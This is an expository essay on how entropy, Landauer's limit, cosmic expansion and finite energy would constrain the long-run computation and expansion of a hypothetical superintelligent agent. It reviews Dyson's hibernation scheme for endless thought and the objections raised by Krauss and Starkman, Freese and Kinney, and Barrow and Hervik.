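# How finite resources and entropy could shape the long-run goals and expansion of a superintelligent agent

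## Entropy, free energy and what an optimising agent needs from them

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical system that far outperforms humans at choosing actions that serve its goals. If such an agent lasted for billions of years and spread beyond its home star, its tightest limits would come from physics. It could reach a limited amount of matter and draw a limited amount of useful energy from it, and it would have to shed waste heat from nearly everything it did. What it would choose to do under those limits depends partly on cosmology and partly on decision theory.

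Most of the physics comes from physical eschatology, a small field that studies how stars, galaxies and the universe as a whole will develop in the far future. Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, dates its serious start to a handful of papers from 1969 onwards. Writers in the field usually speak of "life" or "civilisations", but their results also apply to a single artificial agent wherever the argument uses only energy, matter and computation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) come close to that case in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, where they treat a whole civilisation as one decision-maker that has settled its internal conflicts. Arguments that depend on claims about conscious experience need a separate defence before they can be applied to a machine.

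### Energy that can still do work

A small engine could run on the temperature difference between a cup of hot coffee and the cool room around it. An hour later, the heat has spread through the air and the walls. No energy has disappeared, but it can no longer run an engine because everything is at the same temperature.

Entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state, rose during that hour. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula gives it as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The coffee's heat can be spread among all the molecules of the room in vastly more ways than it can be kept in the cup, so random jostling carries the heat outwards and practically never brings it back. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, apart from tiny fluctuations.

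Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Hot coffee in a cool room has some, but loses it as it cools to room temperature. An agent therefore has to budget free energy and can ignore total energy, which never changes. A related quantity, negentropy, is the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its present entropy.

In the early 1850s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that nature steadily turns mechanical energy into heat that nobody can recover. Hermann von Helmholtz extended the argument to the whole universe, and Ćirković traces the idea of heat death to him, in 1854. Heat death is a state in which no free energy remains and nothing further can happen. Kelvin resisted this conclusion because he doubted that the universe was finite.

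Adams and Laughlin point out in *A Dying Universe* that an expanding universe keeps cooling, so it never settles at the one uniform temperature that the Victorian idea of heat death requires. It could still reach the same end through what they call cosmological heat death, in which space keeps expanding but the entropy in any region that grows with it stops rising, and no process there can do work. In their calculations, something still generates entropy until about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, and they leave open what happens after that.

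### Why computing costs energy

An agent that plans, observes and remembers has to process information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer asked how little energy this could dissipate, and his answer takes a few lines to derive.

Take a memory cell that holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two arrangements are possible, so its entropy is k ln 2. Now erase it, which means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. One arrangement remains, and the entropy is zero. The underlying laws of motion never merge two distinct states of a closed system into one, as Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains, so the entropy that left the cell must turn up somewhere else. The surroundings gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing T times as much heat, which gives Landauer's limit:

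Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and a hundred times as many in deep space.

Erasing a memory cell requires a minimum amount of energy only when the same procedure has to work whatever the cell contains. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2019) gives the example of a bit whose value is already known, which can be left alone or flipped as needed without wasting any energy. Bennett likens erasing a random bit to slowly compressing a gas, which moves entropy into the surroundings without creating more. An ordinary computer does worse because it erases bits whose values its earlier steps had already determined. This is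 like letting the gas expand freely, getting no work from it, and then using work to compress it again.

Conversely, according to *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018), a string of N blank bits can serve as fuel. As the bits drift into random values, a suitable device can turn NkT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. Because blank memory and free energy are convertible at a fixed rate for any given temperature, physicists can count negentropy in bits and treat it as a stock that erasing information uses up. Sandberg and colleagues add that an agent could use up another resource instead, such as a reservoir of aligned particle spins, but it would have to do work to create the reservoir unless it found one ready-made.

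The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's limit is not independent of the second law, and Bennett largely agrees. The limit still constrains an agent's energy budget, since a consequence of the second law is as secure as the law itself. Their other objection would matter more if it were correct. They described a device whose memory ends up in one of two states, L or R. The device runs a different program for each state, and both programs use only reversible steps and finish with the memory in L, so it seems to reset its memory without dissipating energy. Bennett replied that the device dissipates energy where the two programs rejoin, because merging two possible histories into a single next state is a form of erasure.

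Experimenters have also tested the limit directly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites several tests, including a high-precision one by Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014). Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues stress in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) that practical devices still dissipate far more energy than the minimum. Calculations that use kT ln 2 for a far-future agent therefore assume near-perfect engineering and give an upper bound on how much it could compute.

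### What reversible computing saves

The limit applies only to operations that merge states, and a computer can avoid most of them. Bennett showed that any deterministic computation can run as a sequence of reversible steps if the computer keeps a copy of the input. Sandberg and colleagues describe the simplest method. The machine runs the computation, stores every intermediate result, and copies the answer to a separate register. It then runs the computation in reverse, which returns the working memory to its blank state without erasing anything. The machine uses free energy only to set up the input and write the output.

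Friction still wastes energy, but a computer can reduce the loss by running slowly. In what Bennett calls Brownian computers, random thermal motion moves the machine and a weak force biases it in the right direction. The heat released per step is proportional to that force and tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. "Ballistic" computers, in which idealised billiard balls collide in patterns that represent logic, would release no heat even at constant speed, but they would need complete isolation from outside noise. An agent with plenty of time but little free energy would have good reason to run slowly.

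Two limits remain. The first is the supply of blank memory. Creating N blank bits takes at least NkT ln 2 of energy, and an agent with a finite amount of matter has a finite amount of memory to fill. Krauss and Starkman base part of their case against eternal life on this in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Once its memory is full, a system has to reset some of it before it can record a new observation or begin a new calculation. Otherwise it can only reshuffle the data it already has, which they don't count as life. That conclusion is as much a value judgement as a result in physics. An agent whose goal could be satisfied by cycling endlessly through the same states could accept the reshuffling, and would then face only the second limit.

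A real computer must spend energy on correcting errors. Bennett notes that the idealised models rule out hardware faults by assuming infinitely high energy barriers between a bit's two states. Real barriers are finite, so heat occasionally kicks a bit over a barrier of height E, with a probability that varies as e^(−E/kT), and quantum tunnelling lets the bit through even at absolute zero. An error-correcting code can move the fault onto a spare bit, but the machine must erase the spare before using it again, which takes energy like any other erasure.

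Cold surroundings and heavy components make errors rare. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, tunnelling becomes the main source of error and further cooling no longer helps. The hardware also has a limited lifetime. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, calculated that over some 10⁶⁵ years the atoms of any solid tunnel past one another, so rock flows like a liquid. Reversible computing could make a given store of free energy last vastly longer, but an agent that has to keep its memory intact would still deplete it.

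### Expansion, the event horizon and the coldest temperature

The maximum size of the store and the minimum energy needed for erasure both depend on the expansion of space. Cosmologists describe this expansion with the scale factor a(t), a number that changes over time. It equals 1 today, and when it reaches 2, the distances between widely separated galaxies will have doubled. Objects that gravity or chemical forces hold together do not stretch. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that these include planets, galaxies and the Local Group, the collection of some 55 galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs.

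Observations since 1998 indicate that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In the standard model of cosmology, the cause is a cosmological constant, which is a fixed energy density of empty space and the simplest form of dark energy. Matter thins out as space grows, but this energy does not, so it eventually outweighs everything else. Under general relativity, the scale factor then grows exponentially, as e^(Ht) with a constant rate H. Distances between unbound objects will double about every 12 billion years, which matches the factor of 1,000 every 120 billion years given in *The expanding universe* (2017).

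Exponential expansion limits which galaxies a signal can reach. A galaxy at distance d recedes at speed Hd, which equals the speed of light, c, when d is c/H. No signal sent towards a galaxy beyond that distance can reach it. Krauss and Starkman put the limit at about 18 billion light years, using the estimate of dark energy available in 1999. With later data, Ord obtains 17.3 billion light years for the distant future and 16.5 billion for today, when matter still has some influence on the expansion.

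This boundary is the cosmic event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines it as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and says it exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's famous long-exposure images already lie outside it. We see them by light that left long ago, but nothing that happens in them now will ever affect us, nor can an agent here affect them. Ord counts roughly 20 billion galaxies that a light signal could still reach, a number that falls every year. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain within reach.

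The event horizon also has a temperature, called the de Sitter temperature, for much the same quantum reasons that black holes have one. It is proportional to H, and in our universe it is about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The radiation left over from the Big Bang cools in inverse proportion to the scale factor, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will fall below this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. After that the surroundings get no colder. An agent could refrigerate a part of itself further, but the refrigerator would use more free energy than the lower temperature would save.

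The agent cannot use horizon radiation as a permanent power source either. Krauss and Starkman considered the idea and rejected it because, although the radiation would warm a colder body, cooling the body first takes more free energy than the warming returns. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, concludes that life must end once it reaches the radiation's temperature, because it can no longer radiate away its waste heat. With a cosmological constant, the universe therefore ends in something close to the Victorian heat death, at a uniform temperature far lower than Kelvin could have supposed.

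At the de Sitter temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 4 × 10⁵² erasures, some 10³⁰ times as many as today. Because this temperature is a floor, the energy needed per erasure never reaches zero, and an agent with a finite stock of free energy can make only a finite number of erasures.

That stock is finite, but its size is much less certain. Ord puts the total energy inside the event horizon at around 10⁷⁰ joules. About 69 per cent of this is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. Of the matter, some 98 per cent is either dark matter, which hardly interacts with anything, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be hopeless. The usable energy also depends on how the matter is converted. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter spiralling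 into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. At the higher rate, a kilogram would yield about 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, enough for some 10³⁸ bit erasures at 3 kelvin or 10⁶⁸ at the de Sitter temperature.

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant. Ord notes that a somewhat weaker form of acceleration would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. Vaas reviews other possibilities, including a universe that eventually collapses. Tipler's proposal needs such a collapse, and recent evidence that dark energy may be changing has renewed interest in it.

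### A timetable of the far future

Adams and Laughlin worked out when the main sources of free energy will run down. The following sequence combines their dates for stars, galaxies, protons and black holes with Ord's date for when galaxy groups become isolated and the cooling time from Sandberg and colleagues.

| Event | Years from now | Standing of the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of galaxies lose contact with one another | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ | Unconfirmed in part: dark energy must stay constant |
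| Background radiation cools to the de Sitter temperature | about 1.4 × 10¹² | Unconfirmed in part: same assumption, and nobody has observed horizon radiation |
| The last ordinary stars burn out | about 10¹⁴ | Well established |
| Galaxies break up | about 10¹⁹ | Well established |
| Protons decay | perhaps 10³⁷ | Unconfirmed: no experiment has detected it |
| Black holes evaporate | about 10⁶⁵ for one of the Sun's mass, up to 10¹⁰⁰ for one of a galaxy's mass | Unconfirmed: theory predicts it, but nobody has observed it |

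Galaxies break up because close encounters between stars fling most of the stars into empty space. Dyson estimated that 90 to 99 per cent of a galaxy's mass escapes this way, while the rest collapses into a central black hole. The remnants of the escaped stars, mostly cold white dwarfs, would then be the main store of ordinary matter for a very long time.

How long matter can last depends on how quickly protons decay, if they decay at all. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay into lighter particles, and Adams and Laughlin adopt 10³⁷ years as a representative lifetime. The simplest versions of those theories allow anything from 10³² to 10⁴⁹ years, and if only slower kinds of decay occur, matter could last 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ years. Dyson assumed for simplicity that protons never decay, though he acknowledged in a late note that new theories suggested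 otherwise. If protons never decay, his table has all matter turning into iron after 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, and the iron collapsing into black holes or neutron stars after at least 10^(10²⁶) years.

Nearly every known material an agent could use to build its memory and machines contains protons. If protons decay on Adams and Laughlin's schedule, the agent must either finish its work before they do or find a way to compute with electrons, positrons and radiation.

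The order of events matters more than any single date. Galaxy groups lose contact with each other hundreds of times sooner than the last stars burn out, and black holes go on releasing energy for vastly longer than either. An agent that wants distant matter therefore has to collect it early, but can decide much later how to use it.

### What the agent wants the energy for

Physics limits how much an agent could do with its free energy, but what it would choose to do depends on its goals. In decision theory, an optimiser is an agent that gives every possible future a score and picks the action with the highest expected score. Its final goal is whatever the score measures, which it wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve the final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is to answer as many mathematical questions as possible has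 only an instrumental reason to want a galaxy's worth of free energy, because every proof takes memory and memory takes free energy.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources in this way, and much of the case for rapid expansion depends on that assumption. Even if they are right, how much the extra resources help also matters a great deal. For the mathematical agent, twice the free energy might mean twice as many answers, in which case the billionth galaxy is worth as much as the first. Other goals are bounded, meaning their value has a maximum. Suppose the value of using an amount of free energy E is 1 − e^(−E/E₀), where E₀ sets the scale of the task. An agent that has used ten times E₀ has secured all but about one part in 22,000 of the value it could ever gain. Even a very small risk or sacrifice would then outweigh the benefit of acquiring another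 galaxy.

An agent's time preference also affects when it uses its energy. Each joule would power far more computation in the distant future than now, so an agent that values all times equally has a reason to save. An agent that cares much less about distant results than immediate ones will use its energy early anyway.

An optimiser with a finite stock of free energy must decide whether to keep expanding to enlarge it, settle at some size and live on what it has, or eventually stop altogether. Dyson made the first detailed attempt to answer this question, two decades before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion was accelerating. He concluded that a finite store of energy could sustain thought forever.

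## Dyson's plan for thinking forever on a finite store of energy

Dyson set out his plan in a series of lectures in New York in 1978. He assumed a universe with no cosmological constant and too little matter to halt the expansion. The background radiation in such a universe keeps cooling towards absolute zero, so an agent could keep lowering the energy it needs for each thought. Dyson asked whether this energy could fall fast enough for a finite store to power infinitely many thoughts.

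### Slower thought at lower temperatures

Dyson first asked whether consciousness depends on the particular matter in a brain or only on how that matter is organised. If the matter is essential, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when its galaxy runs out of free energy. Dyson assumed as a working hypothesis that only the organisation matters, which would let minds move into computers or clouds of charged dust. For an artificial agent, the question matters only if its goal involves conscious experience. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems needs only computation, which already runs on many kinds of hardware.

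He then proposed what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. It concerns a copy of a creature in which every quantum state of the original has a counterpart with λ times the energy, where λ is less than 1. In symbols, H_c = λUHU⁻¹, where H is the original's Hamiltonian (the quantity that fixes a system's energy levels and how it changes over time), H_c is the copy's Hamiltonian, and U matches the original's states to the copy's. The copy's surroundings are also at λ times the temperature. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive and has the same experiences as the original, but everything in it happens λ times as fast.

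Quantum mechanics makes Dyson's hypothesis plausible, because a system with half the energy in every state passes through the same sequence of states at half the speed. The rule describes a creature redesigned to run on lower energies. Merely cooling a lizard slows it by much more than the rule predicts, because its metabolic rate depends exponentially on temperature. The hypothesis also leaves open whether anyone could build the redesigned copy. Atoms have fixed energy levels, so an engineer would need components with adjustable energies.

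If speed is proportional to temperature, the amount of thinking an agent does by time t is the integral of its temperature T:

u(t) = f ∫ T(t′) dt′

Dyson called u subjective time. He set f to 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that one unit of u corresponds to a "moment of consciousness" lasting about a second at human body temperature. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, reach the same formula without any biology, so their argument applies directly to a machine. They define a computation as a change of state in a quantum system. By the uncertainty principle, a change involving energy E takes at least about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If E is about kT, the number of computations per second is proportional to T.

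Dyson also gave each creature a complexity Q, the entropy it produces per unit of subjective time. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, or roughly 10²³ bits of entropy per one-second moment of consciousness. He put Q for the whole human species at 10³³ bits. Krauss and Starkman doubt that all of a person's Q comes from thinking, since much of the body's metabolism serves other purposes. A well-designed machine might be able to think with a much lower Q.

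The power that an agent needs is then

P = kfQT²

One factor of T comes from the heat released per bit and the other from the slower pace of thought. At half the temperature, an agent thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*, Dyson explained that life depends on signals being stronger than background noise, and that a colder universe has less noise to overcome.

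If nothing else constrained the temperature, this would be enough. Freese and Kinney consider an agent whose temperature T falls with time as t^(−α), with α more than 1/2 and at most 1. The integral of T² is then finite and the integral of T is infinite, so the agent would have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

### Why slowing down is not enough

All the energy the agent uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate into space. Dyson derived an upper limit, proportional to NT³, on the power that a radiator containing N electrons can emit at temperature T. Only a very thin radiator can reach this limit, because a thick one reabsorbs much of its own radiation.

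Heat production falls as T², but the most the radiator can emit falls as T³. Below a certain temperature, the agent therefore generates heat faster than it can get rid of it. Setting the two rates equal gives

T_min ≈ (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin

More electrons would lower this minimum, but an agent with finite matter has a finite number of them. Dyson's example was a society as complex as humanity with the 10⁴² electrons in Earth's biosphere. Its minimum temperature would be 10⁻²¹ kelvin, at which it would use less than 10⁻³⁴ watts. A store of 6 × 10³⁰ joules, roughly what the Sun radiates in a few hours, would last the society some 10⁵⁸ years, but it would still have only a finite number of thoughts before the energy ran out.

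### Hibernation

Dyson's solution was for the agent to spend more and more of its time asleep. It works for a period, then shuts down while its warm radiator keeps shedding heat. If the agent is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average heat production falls to kfQgT², and the minimum temperature falls to g times what it would be without sleep. An agent that reduces g in step with its temperature never reaches the minimum.

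Suppose both the temperature and the active fraction fall as t^(−p). The rate of thought is proportional to gT, or t^(−2p), and the power to gT², or t^(−3p). Take p = 0.4, start the clock at t = 1 and set the constants to 1. The total energy used over all future time is

∫₁^∞ t^(−1.2) dt = 5

Subjective time up to time t is the integral of t^(−0.8), which is 5(t^0.2 − 1) and grows without limit.

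| Time t | Temperature and active fraction, relative to the start | Energy used so far | Subjective time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁵ | 10⁻² | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 4.95 | 495 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

By t = 10⁵ the agent has used nine-tenths of its energy, yet nearly all of its thinking is still to come. The plan works when p is above 1/3 and no greater than 1/2. At p = 0.3 the agent would use infinite energy, because the integral of t^(−0.9) diverges. At p = 0.6 its subjective time would be limited to 5, the value of the integral of t^(−1.2). In the working range, the agent cools more slowly than the background radiation, whose temperature falls at least as fast as t^(−2/3) in a universe without dark energy, so it always has somewhere colder to send its heat.

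Dyson chose p = 3/8. He calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever, starting now, on 6 × 10³⁰ joules. He equated this with the Sun's total output over eight hours, though at its measured output the Sun emits that much in closer to four and a half. The energy of a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

Dyson also found that distant societies could exchange unlimited messages using a finite amount of energy. For a transmitter and a receiver with a kilogram of electrons each, he estimated the total energy at about 10⁹ watt-years, multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with distance. In the universe Dyson assumed, an agent spread over many galaxies would never have to lose contact with its distant parts.

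With p = 0.4, doing twice as much thinking eventually takes 32 times as long. The plan suits an agent that wants to have as many thoughts as possible and does not mind when they happen.

### Why the agent cannot simply collect more energy

An agent would not need to ration its energy this way if it could keep finding more. Krauss and Starkman argue that it can't in any universe that expands forever. They argue that the agent can collect only a finite amount of matter, even if the amount within its horizon grows without limit.

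Their argument covers each kind of energy in turn. When the universe expands enough to double distances, the density of matter falls by a factor of eight. The density of radiation falls by a factor of sixteen, because expansion also stretches the wavelength of light. An agent that stays put has to pull matter in, and only gravity can do this over unlimited distances, since positive and negative charges screen the electric force. But expansion eventually overcomes the gravity of any finite object, except in a spatially flat universe that contains little except matter. Ever larger structures can continue to collapse in such a universe, but the agent would probably end up inside a black hole.

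Traveling to collect matter works no better, because the expansion of the universe slows a moving collector and the agent has to spend energy to restore its speed. For radiation, Krauss and Starkman considered a black hole that grows by absorbing whatever reaches it. It could absorb an infinite amount only if it began with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

They also looked at cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe that do not thin out as they stretch. An agent might cut such a string and consume it from the cut ends. But any process the agent could use to cut strings would also occur naturally. Pairs of black holes would form along the strings and consume them before the agent could.

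Krauss and Starkman exclude "exotic and uncertain strong gravitational effects", such as wormholes, and their result covers only the energy sources they list. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) notes that estimates of such physical limits have changed by orders of magnitude before, both up and down. The result is compatible with Dyson's plan, which assumed a finite store of energy from the start, and it gives his agent a reason to follow the plan.

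### A floor under the temperature

The plan fails in a universe with a cosmological constant. The agent's temperature can fall as t^(−p) only until it reaches the de Sitter temperature, and after that, every thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman were among several cosmologists who reached this conclusion independently.

The number of thoughts is still enormous. For a society with a complexity of 10³³ bits, one moment of thought at the de Sitter temperature takes about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Dyson's 6 × 10³⁰ joules would allow at most 2 × 10⁵⁰ moments, or about 7 × 10⁴² years of experience at one moment per second. If the society had only the biosphere's electrons to radiate its heat, it would need about 10⁸³ years to experience all those moments. Solids flow like liquids after 10⁶⁵ years, so the hardware could fail long before the energy ran out.

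Dyson accepted the point. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites him as writing in 2004 that the plan does not work if the accelerated expansion continues. Freese and Kinney show that he conceded slightly too much, because the outcome depends on whether the density of dark energy stays constant.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1, and the expansion accelerates for any w below −1/3. If w is constant and lies between those two values, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t, which is faster than Dyson's agent needs to cool, so hibernation works again. Freese and Kinney also examined quintessence, a form of dark energy that comes from a slowly changing field φ. They found that the plan works if the field's potential energy varies as φⁿ with n below −2.

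### Waking up on time

Krauss and Starkman doubt that hibernation would work even without a temperature floor, because a sleeping agent needs something to wake it. An ordinary alarm clock is subject to the same scaling rule as the agent. It has a minimum complexity and therefore a minimum temperature, and it uses power the whole time the agent is asleep. As the periods of sleep grow longer, the clock would eventually use up the stored energy.

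A clock that only coasts would avoid this problem. In an article for general readers, Krauss and Starkman imagine two balls that drift towards each other and ring a bell when they meet. For a longer sleep, the agent releases them at a lower speed. If the sleep is long enough, the balls may miss, because the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from setting both the position and the speed of a ball exactly.

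Quantum uncertainty eventually makes any alarm clock of fixed size unreliable, but larger clocks last longer. After a time t, the position of a free ball of mass m is uncertain by about √(ħt/m). For one-kilogram balls a metre apart, this uncertainty becomes as large as the gap after about 3 × 10²⁶ years. For balls ten metres apart, it takes a hundred times as long. An agent could therefore keep building larger clocks, and the energy needed per alarm could even fall as its sleeps grew longer. Still, Krauss and Starkman point out that nobody has yet proposed a specific mechanism that could reliably wake the agent forever on finite energy.

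Breakdowns are a more serious threat. If the clock has a fixed probability q of failing during each sleep, the agent can expect to wake about 1/q times. It has a chance of waking forever only if the failure probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum over all sleeps is finite. Each sleep must be safer than the last, even though it is longer. Spare clocks would help, but an agent with finite matter can build only so many. Quantum tunnelling will also damage the sleeping agent. Contact with the surroundings can suppress tunnelling, but hibernation requires isolation. Dyson does not answer this objection in his paper, and it applies in any expanding universe.

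### Losing heat to an empty sky

The background radiation thins out as it cools. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a finite object will absorb only a finite number of background photons over all future time. After some date, the object will probably never absorb another photon, and it will have lost thermal contact with its surroundings.

A Brownian reversible computer would be impaired most, because it needs a heat bath to run with almost no dissipation. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) raises a related doubt about any model with an unlimited heat bath, including those in which an agent waits for a colder background before computing. A finite volume gives access to only a finite number of photon modes, the separate patterns in which radiation can vibrate, so the bath may be too small to absorb all the entropy.

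Dyson's agent is in a better position because it only has to emit heat, and an object can radiate into empty space without receiving anything back. Its difficulty is the size of the radiator. At 10⁻²¹ kelvin, thermal radiation peaks at a wavelength of about 300 light years. Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's T³ formula fails once the wavelength is much larger than the radiator, because the gaps between the radiator's energy levels then exceed the available thermal energy and emission drops exponentially.

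The radiator would therefore have to grow as it cooled. On Dyson's schedule, the wavelength of its radiation increases as t^p, which is slower than the expansion of the universe, so the expansion does not rule out a large enough radiator. But a fixed amount of matter would have to spread over an ever larger region and still work as one device. Krauss and Starkman concede that a radiator might keep up if its density fell along with the expansion, but they regard the growth itself as a serious challenge.

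### Finite memory and finitely many states

Even if the agent solves all these problems and can wake and cool itself forever, its finite memory can take only finitely many states. Krauss and Starkman therefore conclude that it would end up repeating the same thoughts forever.

Dyson thought it "hardly worthwhile to be immortal" if one had to erase one's origins to make room for new experience. He accepted that the number of available atoms limits digital memory, and suggested storing memories in continuous quantities instead. An agent could, for example, store a number in the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, it could measure the angle more precisely, so the number of digits stored would grow as the logarithm of physical time. Subjective time grows much faster, as a power of physical time, so the agent could permanently remember a smaller and smaller share of its life. Dyson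 acknowledged that this would severely limit how quickly it could acquire lasting knowledge.

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that a finite system eventually runs out of lower energy states. Whenever a computer erases a bit, it gives off heat and loses energy. If its fuel counts as part of the system, infinitely many erasures require an infinite series of energy states, each lower than the last. Such a series could fit within a finite total energy only if the states got closer and closer together towards the bottom, but a finite system has a lowest state with a gap above it. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy, and computation stops.

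This argument assumes that the system stays the same size. A quantum particle in a box of width L has energy levels whose spacing is proportional to 1/L², so the spacing shrinks as the box grows. If the box keeps growing fast enough, the spacing never permanently exceeds the thermal energy.

Freese and Kinney apply similar reasoning to the whole region inside the event horizon. The horizon limits how long a wavelength can be, and therefore how low an energy can be. If the horizon grows, lower energy states keep becoming available. Freese and Kinney call the idea speculative and admit that a system with this property may not count as finite. They also accept that an agent cannot obtain material for more memory as long as expansion accelerates, so it might think forever but would have to forget some of its earlier thoughts.

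### Analogue and digital life

Dyson and his critics argued by email for about two years. Neither side would concede at first, according to Dyson's talk abstract in NASA Goddard's *Life in the Universe*. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) then proposed that each side was right about a different kind of life. Digital life stores and processes information in discrete states, like a computer, while analogue life uses continuous quantities, like a slide rule. He conceded that digital life must end but maintained that analogue life might survive.

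Dyson's example was the Black Cloud, an intelligent cloud of dust grains from a science fiction novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The grains interact through electric and magnetic forces. In the far future, each grain would be frozen into its lowest internal energy state, but the grains would still move relative to one another, and the cloud could use that motion to store and process information.

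Dyson said that the number of quantum states available to each grain would grow as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size L. This is because electric and gravitational energies vary as 1/L, so the grains' kinetic energy also falls as 1/L and their momentum as L^(−1/2). The number of states is proportional to the volume of space available, L³, times the volume of the range of momenta, L^(−3/2), which gives L^(3/2). Each grain therefore gains states as the cloud expands and cools, and no fixed energy gap ever stops this increase.

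Krauss and Starkman replied that "over the long haul life is digital", meaning that quantum physics, with its discrete states, ultimately sets the limits.

Dyson's reply depends on the cloud's growth, not on whether the cloud is analogue or digital. If a digital bit were recorded by which half of the cloud a grain occupies, it would also benefit from the expansion, while an analogue device of fixed size would still have an energy gap. The reply answers the objection about energy levels, at least in a universe where a cloud can keep growing. But a working computer needs more than a growing number of available states, and Dyson did not explain how the cloud would control its grains, correct its errors or avoid the breakdowns that threaten the alarm clock.

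Dyson also mentioned a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that an idealised analogue computer can produce numbers no digital computer can. He acknowledged that the theorem does not show that analogue life would last longer in the cold.

### Power from uneven expansion

In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), Barrow and Hervik challenged the assumption that usable energy must run out. They considered universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions, whereas Dyson and his critics had treated the rate as the same in every direction.

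If an agent sends out light at the same temperature in all directions, the light is stretched more in directions where space expands faster, which cools it more. An engine can run on the resulting temperature differences. The energy ultimately comes from gravitational waves that keep the expansion uneven.

The outcome depends on whether the unevenness in the expansion lasts. In a flat universe full of ordinary matter it fades too quickly, but in many open universes it settles at a constant fraction Σ of the overall expansion rate. The average scale factor then grows as t^(1/(1+2Σ)). Barrow and Hervik found that an engine in such a universe could generate entropy without limit, and so process an unlimited amount of information. This holds for any Σ above zero, even if the engine's efficiency slowly declines towards zero.

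But their calculation adds up the entropy generated in a region that expands with the universe. An engine of fixed size would occupy a share of that region that shrinks as 1/a³, where a is the scale factor. In their formula, the efficiency then falls too quickly for the total to be infinite. To avoid this, the agent would have to use a finite amount of matter to build an engine that grows with space itself. The result shows that a supply of free energy need not run out, but not that a finite agent could collect an endless amount of it.

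Barrow and Hervik also require space to be infinite in the main type of universe they study. If space closes back on itself in such a universe, the unevenness has to vanish.

### Which replies survive a cosmological constant

None of these replies allows endless thought if there is a true cosmological constant. Barrow and Hervik acknowledge that, in their own scheme, exponential expansion smooths out the unevenness so quickly that information processing must eventually stop. Freese and Kinney's reply needs a growing horizon, but a cosmological constant keeps the horizon at a fixed size.

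Dyson's cloud fails because it has to grow forever. Once a cloud with the mass of the Sun is more than about 360 light years in radius, the outward push of dark energy at its edge exceeds the cloud's own gravity. Noyes and Lindesay give a more general reason in *Scientific Eschatology*. The entropy of the region inside the event horizon is at most about 10¹²² bits, a limit proportional to the horizon's area, so no memory inside it can hold more than that, whether analogue, digital or quantum. They also suggest that a society could run an engine on the horizon's heat forever, an idea that Krauss and Starkman had already rejected.

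An agent could still get more thoughts from its finite energy by using reversible computing, and perhaps quantum computing. Freese and Kinney estimate that, at best, a quantum computer of complexity log₂ Q could do the work of a conventional computer of complexity Q. For Q = 10³³, log₂ Q is about 110, so the energy needed per moment would fall by a factor of about 10³¹, though the total number of thoughts would still be finite. The estimate is very optimistic, since known quantum algorithms offer savings on that scale only for special problems.

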